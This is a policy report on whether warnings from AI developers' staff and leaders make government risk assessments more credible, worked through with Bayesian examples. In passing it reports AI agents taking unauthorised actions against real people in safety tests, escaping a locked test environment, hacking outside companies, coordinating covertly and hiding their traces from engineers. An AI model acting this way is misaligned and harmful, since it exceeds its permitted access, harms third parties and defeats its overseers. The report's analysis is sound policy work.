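# Whether public warnings from AI developers' own staff and leaders make government risk assessments more credible

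## Who warns, who assesses, and what credibility means here

Employees, executives and founders of the companies that train the most capable AI models have increasingly said in public since 2023 that their own technology may be gravely dangerous. In this report, an insider warning is any such statement by someone who works or has worked for an AI developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. Over the same years, several governments began to judge the danger themselves through testing institutes, intelligence services, ministries and commissioned panels. This report calls their official judgements government risk assessments. People who follow AI policy disagree about whether the warnings make these assessments more credible, make them less credible, or have little effect.

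On 4 August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests AI models, disclosed that AI agents (models that work through many steps on their own) had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during a routine cybersecurity test. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), staff ran the test 122 times on seven models and found 19 such actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. AISI found no resulting harm. It noted that its staff had deliberately opened internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and that in some runs faulty instructions had led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules.

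A week earlier, more than 500 Anthropic employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter warning that AI development might outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. In September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned over similar fears.

A member of Parliament who read all this had seen both an official finding and warnings from the model's own makers. AISI described what agents had done in ten test runs, while the employees were forecasting where the whole field might go. Still, she might reasonably wonder whether the employees' warnings were a reason to rely more heavily on the institute's finding.

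### Four kinds of warner

Current staff can see unreleased models, failed experiments and how much effort goes into safety work, which outsiders cannot, though most staff see only their own part of it. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind who goes by Xerxes wrote on signing the July letter that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), collects that statement and seven others from signatories. Employees who speak this way may risk their standing with their employer, though much less so when the employer agrees with them. Those who own shares also have a financial interest in their company looking formidable.

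Former staff can speak more freely, but what they know becomes outdated within months. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Coxon had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before his equity vested and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Other former staff keep their shares or take jobs at a rival or an advocacy group, and readers need to know which of these applies.

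Chief executives have the widest view of a company's plans and finances, but they usually learn about its experiments secondhand. They also have the most to gain or lose from its valuation and from what any rules require. Sam Altman of OpenAI told reporters on Capitol Hill in July 2026 that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI development, which he thought was "in everyone's interest".

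Companies also warn in their own name, and can release facts that no employee could safely publish alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists several examples from that year. In June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause development and disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. In July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. But a company that warns its product is dangerously capable is also advertising that it is capable. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it judged the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, and sceptics accused it of exaggerating, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts.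 Such warnings can also hurt the company, because officials may believe them and restrict what it sells.

These categories overlap. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the employees' letter, both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Anyone who treats the staff, the executives and the companies as three separate sources is probably counting some of the same testimony more than once.

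### What governments produce, and how much of it comes from developers

The most direct kind of assessment is a test of a particular model. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) told Parliament in April that AISI's job is to build an evidence base that informs government decisions and helps to make AI more secure. By then AISI had tested more than 30 models, in close collaboration with the companies. It depends on developers for access to the models, often before release and with their filters off, but its measurements are its own because it designs the tests, runs them and interprets the results.

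That access is voluntary. In July, Narayan said that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had all given AISI their recent core models before release, and he did not rule out making this a legal requirement, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Two months later, Anthropic declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report cited in Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily spot such gaps because, as Narayan had said in January, the government gives no running commentary on which models it tests.

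AISI also has no power to make a developer reduce a risk and can only advise it to, as the Substack writer oliritchie notes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made a similar complaint in July when it called for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, as MLex reports in *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

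The American counterpart is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its mandate is to be industry's main government contact for testing and research on commercial AI. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May notice from its parent institute, NIST, reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Companies also take part by agreement here.

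CAISI's position has since weakened. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, found in November that the centre had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research, and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had already reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials there. Some critics fear political appointees will soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others expect the move to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

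The Commerce Department has binding powers, but they are separate from CAISI's testing agreements. In June it barred Anthropic from offering its two strongest models to foreigners without a licence. According to a University of Surrey press release, the company could not separate foreign from domestic users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone until the controls ended on 1 July.

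Intelligence agencies make a different kind of assessment, mostly out of public view. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the threshold and decides which models cross it. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to those models before their first trusted outside users receive them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that giving both roles to one office, with no outside check, weakens the framework's credibility. The White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). National risk registers, such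 as the British government's list of the emergencies it plans for, are public but very general, and condense expert judgement and intelligence into a few paragraphs. Outsiders cannot tell how much developers contributed to either the classified assessments or the registers.

Governments also commission reports. Trump has asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for one on AI risks. How much developers contribute to such reports depends on whom the writers consult, and it can be a lot. The consultancy Gladstone AI drew partly on conversations with employees of the leading developers for its 2024 report to the US State Department on catastrophic AI risk.

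The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to a joint assessment by many governments. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and about 30 countries and several international organisations back it. The second edition appeared in February 2026. The report reviews published research and does not test models itself. That research includes a good deal by AI developers about their own systems, and on matters such as behaviour inside the companies, there is often little else to review.

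### Credibility, and three things it is easy to confuse

In this report, the credibility of an assessment means how far a reader relies on it, which depends on the reader as much as on the assessment. Credibility is different from correctness, since people have relied on official findings that turned out to be wrong and ignored some that were correct.

In an invented example, a minister thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model could break into a small company's network unaided. AISI reports that it can, and she raises her estimate to 60%. Her odds have gone from 1:9 to 3:2, a 13.5-fold increase, so she treated the report as 13.5 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Statisticians call this figure a likelihood ratio, and here it measures how credible she finds the report.

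Now suppose she first reads a warning from the developer's staff, which alone raises her estimate from 10% to 30%. If she then gives AISI's report exactly the same weight as before, she ends at about 85%. She is far more worried than she would have been without the warning, but the report is no more credible to her. The warning makes the assessment more credible only if the staff's testimony gives her some reason to think the institute's tests are sound, so that she goes past 85%. If she stops short of 85%, perhaps because she suspects that the company influenced both, the warning has made the assessment less credible.

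Belief in the risk does not guarantee trust in the body that assesses it, and neither guarantees government action. Because they take AI risk seriously, critics of CAISI's move towards the White House doubt how freely the centre will be able to report. In Britain, the government's institute reported agents targeting real people, and two days later its testing was still voluntary.

A warning from a developer's staff can also make an assessment less credible when the assessment finds little risk. If AISI had found Mythos 5 harmless, a reader who trusted a warning from Anthropic's staff would have trusted the institute less.

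Credibility also depends on the reader. A government's own officials may see classified results and question the testers, while legislators mostly rely on what ministers tell them. The public has even less to go on, and many people will probably see only a single post, such as Coxon's announcement, which had more than 115 million views within about a day. Other governments must decide whether to rely on tests they did not run, on models built in a country that may be a rival. Some seem willing to do so. The British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in April that many countries wanted to learn from AISI after it tested Mythos Preview, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

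### How a warning reaches an assessment

One route to credibility is corroboration, in which insiders and officials reach similar conclusions and a reader compares them. For example, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, a level at which no model had succeeded before April 2025. It was also the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. These results support Anthropic's claim of a leap in ability, but they only partly support the claim of danger, because the simulated network had no active defenders and AISI declined to conclude that the model could attack a well-defended one.

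Insiders' views can also enter the assessment itself, as when a commissioned report draws on interviews with a developer's staff, or when a minister bases an official position on expert opinion. Asked in February about preparations for a loss of control over AI, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that many experts take the possibility seriously. Some of those experts work for the developers. If an official judgement is based on their views, quoting the same people in support of it adds no further evidence.

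Finally, a warning can prompt an assessment that might not otherwise have happened. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes how governments responded to the argument over Anthropic's claims by wanting independent verification. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, a letter published by the UK Parliament asked what assessment the government had made of the incident. Such a warning may not make the eventual finding any more credible.

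There are three competing views on whether insider warnings make official risk assessments more credible. The first is that they do, because the people who know the technology best are speaking against their own interest and officials are finding the same thing. The second is that they make the assessments less credible, because the warnings serve the companies' interests and make an official assessment look like an extension of the industry's message. The third is that insiders' words matter little either way, and readers should go by what companies and governments do and by test results.

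## The view that insider warnings add credibility

In September 2026, the week after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which he runs, appealed to Congress to listen to the people who build AI. Carson (2026) wrote in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow down* that warnings used to come from outside researchers and policymakers but were now coming from Coxon, Amodei and Altman. Amodei was asking the industry to slow down, and Altman had publicly agreed with him. Carson thought this convergence made it hard to keep arguing that regulation could wait.

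He also relied on reports that OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had just published on that summer's hacking incident. Hundreds of agents had taken part, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and had then tried to hide their traces from OpenAI's engineers.

Carson was asking for laws and did not vouch for any official assessment. His argument makes a body like AISI more credible only if insiders know something that officials and their readers do not, and would probably say it only if they believed it.

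### What insiders can see

Carson pointed out that companies are still training and testing the most capable models internally, and that outsiders can see them only with permission. METR and Redwood Research investigated the OpenAI incident at the company's discretion, and the company set the timetable and scope.

Staff also know things about their companies that a government institute could not learn by testing models. William Saunders, who had spent three years at OpenAI, told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that the company had long had security gaps that would have let him or hundreds of colleagues steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4 (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2024). If an intelligence agency judged that a foreign power might steal such models but could not publish its evidence, a reader who believed Saunders would have some reason to believe the agency.

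Some signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" also described what they see at work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of the base models behind Claude, wrote that models do more of that work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments, and that this had significantly sped up progress. His comment is one of 70 in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the signatory list by the GitHub user akrolsmir. Others offered no inside information. A data engineer at Meta cited the hack of Hugging Face, which had been in the news for a week. Officials already have that evidence, so the comment adds only one more person's reaction to it.

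Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, described a different gap at the same Senate hearing. Toner (2024) said in her *Written testimony* that people in policy circles often dismissed talk of human-level AI as science fiction or marketing. She said many scientists and engineers inside the companies thought it achievable within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. Many of them also thought it could be incredibly dangerous. If legislators assume that nobody in the industry believes this, an official assessment that discusses losing control of AI will look eccentric to them. Hearing the same concern from insiders removes that objection. But Toner also called the science of measuring AI risk "extremely immature" and said that no good neutral method existed for settling disagreements between experts, which means insiders lack one too.

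### Advice that goes against the adviser's leaning

The senators had another reason to believe their witnesses. Josh Hawley remarked that the executives who had testified before them always seemed to have a large financial interest in what they said, whereas these witnesses had less of a stake in "painting that rosy picture". People often give extra weight to a statement against interest, a claim that appears to harm the person making it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* extends this reasoning to current staff and executives, who have "the strongest incentives to keep the race going" but are asking for restraint anyway.

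The political scientist Randall Calvert developed a formal version of this idea in *The value of biased information* (1985). He found that a rational decision maker who has to rely on imperfect advice should sometimes seek out advisers who share her own leaning, even when their advice is no easier to get. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, argued that this is because an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser cannot.

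In a made-up example, an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is gravely dangerous, and would restrict it only if she thought the chance was above 40%. A neutral adviser would warn her in 80% of cases where the danger is grave and 20% of cases where it is not. His warning multiplies her odds by four, which raises her estimate to 31%, and she still lets the model go ahead. A second adviser sees similar evidence but wants the model released, so he warns only when the evidence is overwhelming, which happens in 40% of the grave cases and 4% of the others. His warning multiplies her odds by ten, which raises her estimate to 53%, and she restricts the model. Only the second adviser could change her decision, although his reassurance would tell her little because he gives it most of the time whether or not the danger is grave.

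By this reasoning, the most informative warnings come from people nobody expected to warn. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, but readers would expect someone in his job to be worried. Altman, whom Axios describes as a leading proponent of faster AI development, is a more surprising source. He said that the Hugging Face breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it had made OpenAI pause its own model training. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI signed the July letter while declaring himself firmly opposed to regulatory capture (rules that come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain) and deeply wary of how governments might use AI, so his signature is probably better evidence for the letter's request than an enthusiast's.

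The argument fails if the reader misjudges the adviser's bias. Someone who thinks frightening claims help sell AI will assume that companies are biased towards warning, and will discount their warnings.

Calvert's model also leaves out strategy. In Letterie and Swank's *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (1997), the adviser chooses his message to get the policy he wants. They found that a leader learns most from an adviser who shares her leaning, but may need a different one to persuade a sceptical parliament. Suppose a minister proposes a safety rule whose net effects could be anywhere from −10 to +10, with every value equally likely, and parliament will pass it only if it expects them to be at least 5. An adviser as keen as the minister endorses the rule whenever its effects are above −3. His endorsement implies an average of 3.5, so parliament votes no. An industry adviser endorses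 it only when the effects are above 6, which implies an average of 8, so parliament votes yes. But the industry adviser endorses the rule only a fifth of the time, which is a drawback for the minister. Carson's appeal to Congress is similar because he relies on people whom legislators would expect to oppose restraint.

### What a warning does to trust in the assessor

The arguments so far explain why a warning might make people more worried. A model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann can help work out whether it also makes them trust an official assessor. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) tested the model's predictions in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*. In the model, a reader is unsure whether a source is reliable. A reliable source reports the truth, while an unreliable one reports at random. Each report changes both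 what the reader believes and how much she trusts the source.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a grave risk and a 50% chance that the assessor is reliable. A reliable assessor can make honest mistakes, so it reports a grave risk 80% of the time if the risk is grave and 20% of the time if it is not. An unreliable assessor reports a grave risk half the time either way. An insider, working independently of the assessor, issues a warning 60% of the time if the risk is grave and 20% of the time if it is not, so the warning has a likelihood ratio of 3.

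| Case | Starting probability | Chance of a "grave" report | After the report | Chance of a warning | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grave risk, reliable assessor | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.6 | 0.024 |
| Grave risk, unreliable assessor | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.6 | 0.015 |
| No grave risk, reliable assessor | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.090 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| No grave risk, unreliable assessor | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.2 | 0.045 |
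| Total | 1.00 | | 0.380 | | 0.102 |

The official first considers the report alone. Multiplying each case's starting probability by its chance of producing a "grave" report gives four products that add up to 0.380. The two cases in which the risk is grave account for 0.065, so her belief in grave risk rises from 10% to 17%. The two cases in which the assessor is reliable account for 0.130, so her trust in the assessor falls from 50% to 34%.

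Her trust falls because she already thought grave risk was unlikely. She would expect a reliable assessor to report "grave" 26% of the time and an unreliable one 50% of the time. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives the everyday example of a text message asking for money, which is worrying when it comes from a relative but looks like a scam when it comes from an acquaintance.

Adding the warning means multiplying each product by the chance of a warning, which gives a new total of 0.102. The grave cases make up 0.039 of that total and the reliable cases 0.042, so belief in grave risk rises to 38% and trust in the assessor recovers to 41%.

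The alarming report reduced the official's trust in the assessor, and the warning has restored only part of it. For her trust to return to 50%, she would need to have thought grave risk as likely as not before she read the report. Bringing her to that view would take a likelihood ratio of 9, which two independent warnings of this strength would provide. A third would raise her trust to about 57%.

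As with the minister in the earlier example, though, the report itself carries no more weight than before, because it multiplies the official's odds by 1.86 with or without the warning. Her opinion of the assessor has improved, which affects how she treats its next report. If that report announced an unrelated grave risk, with the same error rates, it would multiply her odds by 1.66, compared with 1.52 if she had never heard the warning.

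The effect reverses if the assessor finds no grave risk. Such a report would raise the official's trust to 60% without the warning but only to 57% with it.

### A thousand signatures

The example involves one insider, but more than 1,200 people signed "Pacing the Frontier". If each signature were an independent warning with a likelihood ratio of 3, ten of them would multiply the official's odds by about 59,000 and almost settle the question.

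The signatories are not independent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) recounts the finding by decision theorists Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler that experts who share backgrounds, methods or data largely repeat one another. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) shows that if every pair of equally good experts has the same correlation ρ, then N of them are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent experts, which can never exceed 1/ρ. The 1,200 signatories are therefore equivalent to about two independent experts if the correlation is 0.5, or about ten if it is 0.1.

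Nobody appears to have measured this correlation among AI developers' staff, but there are good reasons to think it is high. Of the 1,134 people who had signed the statement by the first evening, 533 worked at Anthropic. Many were reacting to the same few incidents. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. People also move between the companies, as Coxon did, and take their views with them.

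On the other hand, the companies are rivals with different models and separate internal results, so each company's staff have at least some evidence that the others lack. Counting each company as one witness, for a total of about four, is probably more accurate than counting each signature as one.

The letter asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. thezvi admired the wording because people could sign it without endorsing any particular view of the danger. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed but wrote that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that an attempt at pacing could do more harm than good without proper care, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. Officials would be wrong to count these two signatures as reports of grave risk.

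It is also unclear why other employees did not sign. An early count quoted by thezvi, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed. The rest may have disagreed with the letter, worried about their jobs or not seen it.

An insider's warning adds much less than the factor of 3 in the example if it rests on the same source as the official report, such as OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face hack. An official may therefore learn more from one insider with his own evidence than from several trusted experts who have all read the same material, even if the insider is more biased. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a trusted adviser and a better-informed but more biased one. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may first stop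 consulting the trusted adviser, because that keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, she drops the informed adviser instead.

### Who joins these companies, and what they are expert in

Some insiders were worried before they saw an unreleased model. Xerxes Dotiwalla, the Google DeepMind safety researcher, wrote of choosing a career in AI safety because of a belief that highly capable AI could go very well or very badly. If an insider would have given the same warning on their first day at work, readers learn little from it about what the insider has seen since. A change of mind is better evidence of that. For example, Stephanie Chan, a Google research scientist with a decade in AI, wrote that progress had surprised her every few months in recent years, even though she kept updating her predictions.

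Self-selection can also make AI companies' staff more optimistic, which makes their warnings more telling. People who think that building advanced AI is indefensible mostly do not apply to build it, and some employees who come to think so leave. Whether self-selection makes staff more worried or more optimistic overall probably varies by company. Anthropic's signing rate was five times Google's, perhaps because the company attracts worried people, but its chief executive had also signed, which made signing safer.

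Being good at building AI is also different from being good at judging its dangers. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two broad camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated. Agreement that the risks were overstated was highest among industry professionals, averaging 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers.

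Field suspected that many sceptics did not know the arguments. In the survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that humans can always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

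The sample has other weaknesses. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. Only about 18 respondents worked in industry, not necessarily at the leading developers. The survey also predates the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some respondents' views. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that technical expertise alone leads people to one view of the risk.

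Field also gave each respondent one of four texts to read. One was an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, in which former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner warns about rapid AI progress. Another was a *Wired* article about preventing misuse of AI, which did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but Field found no statistically significant difference between the texts' effects.

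## The view that insider warnings subtract credibility

Critics who distrust insider warnings rarely accuse the insiders of lying. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), did not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believed what they said, but complained that such fears make the industry's work look supremely important and worthy of vast investment. A reader who agrees with him will learn little from an insider's warning, and may also become suspicious of an official assessor who gives the same warning.

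### Danger as advertising

Seymour called this "criti-hype", a word that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, the communication professor Michael Serazio (2026) argued that companies with such high valuations need to be selling something very powerful, and that customers will assume an AI that can wipe out civilisation can also handle their email. He thought a warning could be accurate and still work as an advertisement.

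In September 2026, Garance Burke of the Associated Press investigated what the companies stood to gain. Her report, which ABC News published as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), connects the warnings to the approaching midterm elections and both companies' plans to sell shares. It also describes how the companies used Coxon's resignation to present themselves as cautious market leaders, although he had wanted a pause. The Hürriyet Daily News version, *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026), reports that Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the investment research firm PitchBook, thought the calls for caution were meant to win over investors.

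The timing is suggestive, but the warnings also followed a summer in which AI agents had hacked real companies, and those hacks explain the warnings at least as well. An Anthropic spokesperson told Burke that the company had been calling for regulation for several years.

Some investors think the warnings are bad for business. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that Gavin Baker complained on a podcast in August that Amodei was turning the public against AI, which has fed opposition to new data centres. Serazio's own research also gives some reason to doubt his argument. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. If fear of extinction sold subscriptions, the companies would presumably use it in their commercials.

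Investors might respond differently from customers, and Anthropic's share prospectus, published in October, offers a way to check. It says the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Risks fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The risk section is 69,800 words long, more than four times the length of Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

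However, the law requires any company selling shares to disclose what could hurt its investors, and many of Anthropic's 93 pages cover ordinary matters such as keeping key staff. A careful lawyer would probably include extinction whether the chance was large or tiny, so its inclusion is weak evidence of how large the risk is.

Anthropic did choose the wording of its filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the document closely and concluded that the company was playing the danger down to sound normal. The filing mentioned existential risk only briefly, whereas a company using the danger as advertising would be expected to emphasize it to investors. But in a letter in the same filing, the founders told prospective shareholders that they had started Anthropic in large part to help the world avoid AI's dangers, so the company does seem to be promoting its caution, if not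 the danger itself.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) answered the charge that AI safety is a corporate plot by citing people with no AI products to sell. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Alexander also found that Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

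This makes it hard to believe that the companies invented the fear to sell products. But it is better evidence that the insiders are sincere than that their testimony is valuable. Alexander argues that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people who never worked at one. If so, a reader could rely on the outsiders and lose little. Amodei became convinced in 2013, before Anthropic existed, so his concern did not originate in anything he saw there.

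The earlier example of the official can show how much a sales motive matters. The alarming report cut her trust in the assessor from 50% to 34%, and an insider's warning raised it to 41%. She assumed the insider would warn 60% of the time if the risk was grave and 20% of the time if it was not.

If she decides that marketing raises the second figure to 50%, the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. Her belief in grave risk then ends at 20% instead of 38%. Her trust in the assessor ends at 35%, almost exactly where the report alone had left it, so the warning gives her almost no evidence but doesn't reduce the assessor's credibility.

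A sales motive would make a warning evidence against the danger only if companies warned more often when their technology was less dangerous. Serazio comes close to suggesting this when he writes that the sales pitch has grown more frenzied as AI's economics have become more precarious. Anthropic does not fit that pattern well. Kahn notes that its annualized revenue had reached a reported $65 billion by August, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025.

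### Conduct that contradicts the words

Over about two weeks in June 2026, Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown, filed confidential paperwork to sell shares and released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model so far. OpenAI proposed an international body with the power to slow AI development and filed its own paperwork the same day. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* sets these events side by side and adds that both companies were giving away extra usage to attract developers.

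In July, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that several of the reviewers were already worried about advanced AI. Anyone can still check their finding against the companies' published pledges.

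In November, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build the technology it warned about. The signatories included Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster technological progress under the name Beff Jezos, and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks advanced AI could kill everyone. The Center for AI Safety, which regularly issues its own warnings about AI, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had also signed.

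People like Soares distrust Anthropic because they believe the danger is real. They have no obvious reason to think less of AISI's tests of its models, and may want more of them. So the charge of hypocrisy can damage a company's reputation without making AISI less credible.

The companies argue that stopping alone would achieve little. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. A company that feared AI but expected its rivals to carry on might keep building to influence how the technology turned out. A company without that fear would also keep building, so releasing new models is weak evidence of whether a company fears AI. The weakened pledges are harder to explain this way, because the companies already had rivals when they made those pledges.

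OpenAI could also point out that it paused parts of its training for two weeks after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August.

The charge is weaker against individual employees. The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" spoke for themselves, and most of them do not decide when their company releases a model or sells shares. But they help build the models, so a critic can fairly ask why they stay. Seymour thought they stay because they expect less conscientious people to build the technology if they leave. That reason is consistent with a sincere warning, but it also helps them justify keeping a well-paid job.

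### Distraction from present harms

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction was once again pushing aside dangers that already exist. She cited military AI systems, which she said "are already used to kill people". Shoker is a former insider who is also giving a warning, so readers who trust insiders have to decide which of them to follow.

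*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), written for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, contrasts AI executives with the tobacco executives who met in New York in 1953. The tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead draw attention to possible future harms, which makes current harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and lets the companies claim that only they can control what they have made.

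Kayser-Bril's main evidence comes from Europe. A 2021 European Commission document on AI risks did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the wording of a statement on extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. She then praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. Some months later, by his account, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. The order of events fits his theory, but also fits a simpler one in which officials took the new models seriously and separately gave in to pressure from business.

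The charge also depends on people having a limited amount of concern. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. According to the University of Zurich, where they did the research, people stayed alert to present threats even after seeing apocalyptic warnings. This is good evidence about public opinion, but Shoker was talking about priorities. Attention to one risk could still crowd out another in a legislature with limited time for hearings or a testing institute with limited staff.

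The 2026 warnings also concerned less remote dangers than those of 2023. Altman and several signatories of the July letter were reacting to hacks that had already happened. An assessor who investigates such incidents is studying both a present harm and a possible sign of worse ones.

### Regulatory capture

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). His theory is that frightened governments will pass strict rules that Anthropic can easily follow but start-ups cannot. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

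Sacks extended the argument to official assessors in August 2026. He said a federal AI agency would be "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the state offices that license American drivers, and would hold models in long approval queues.

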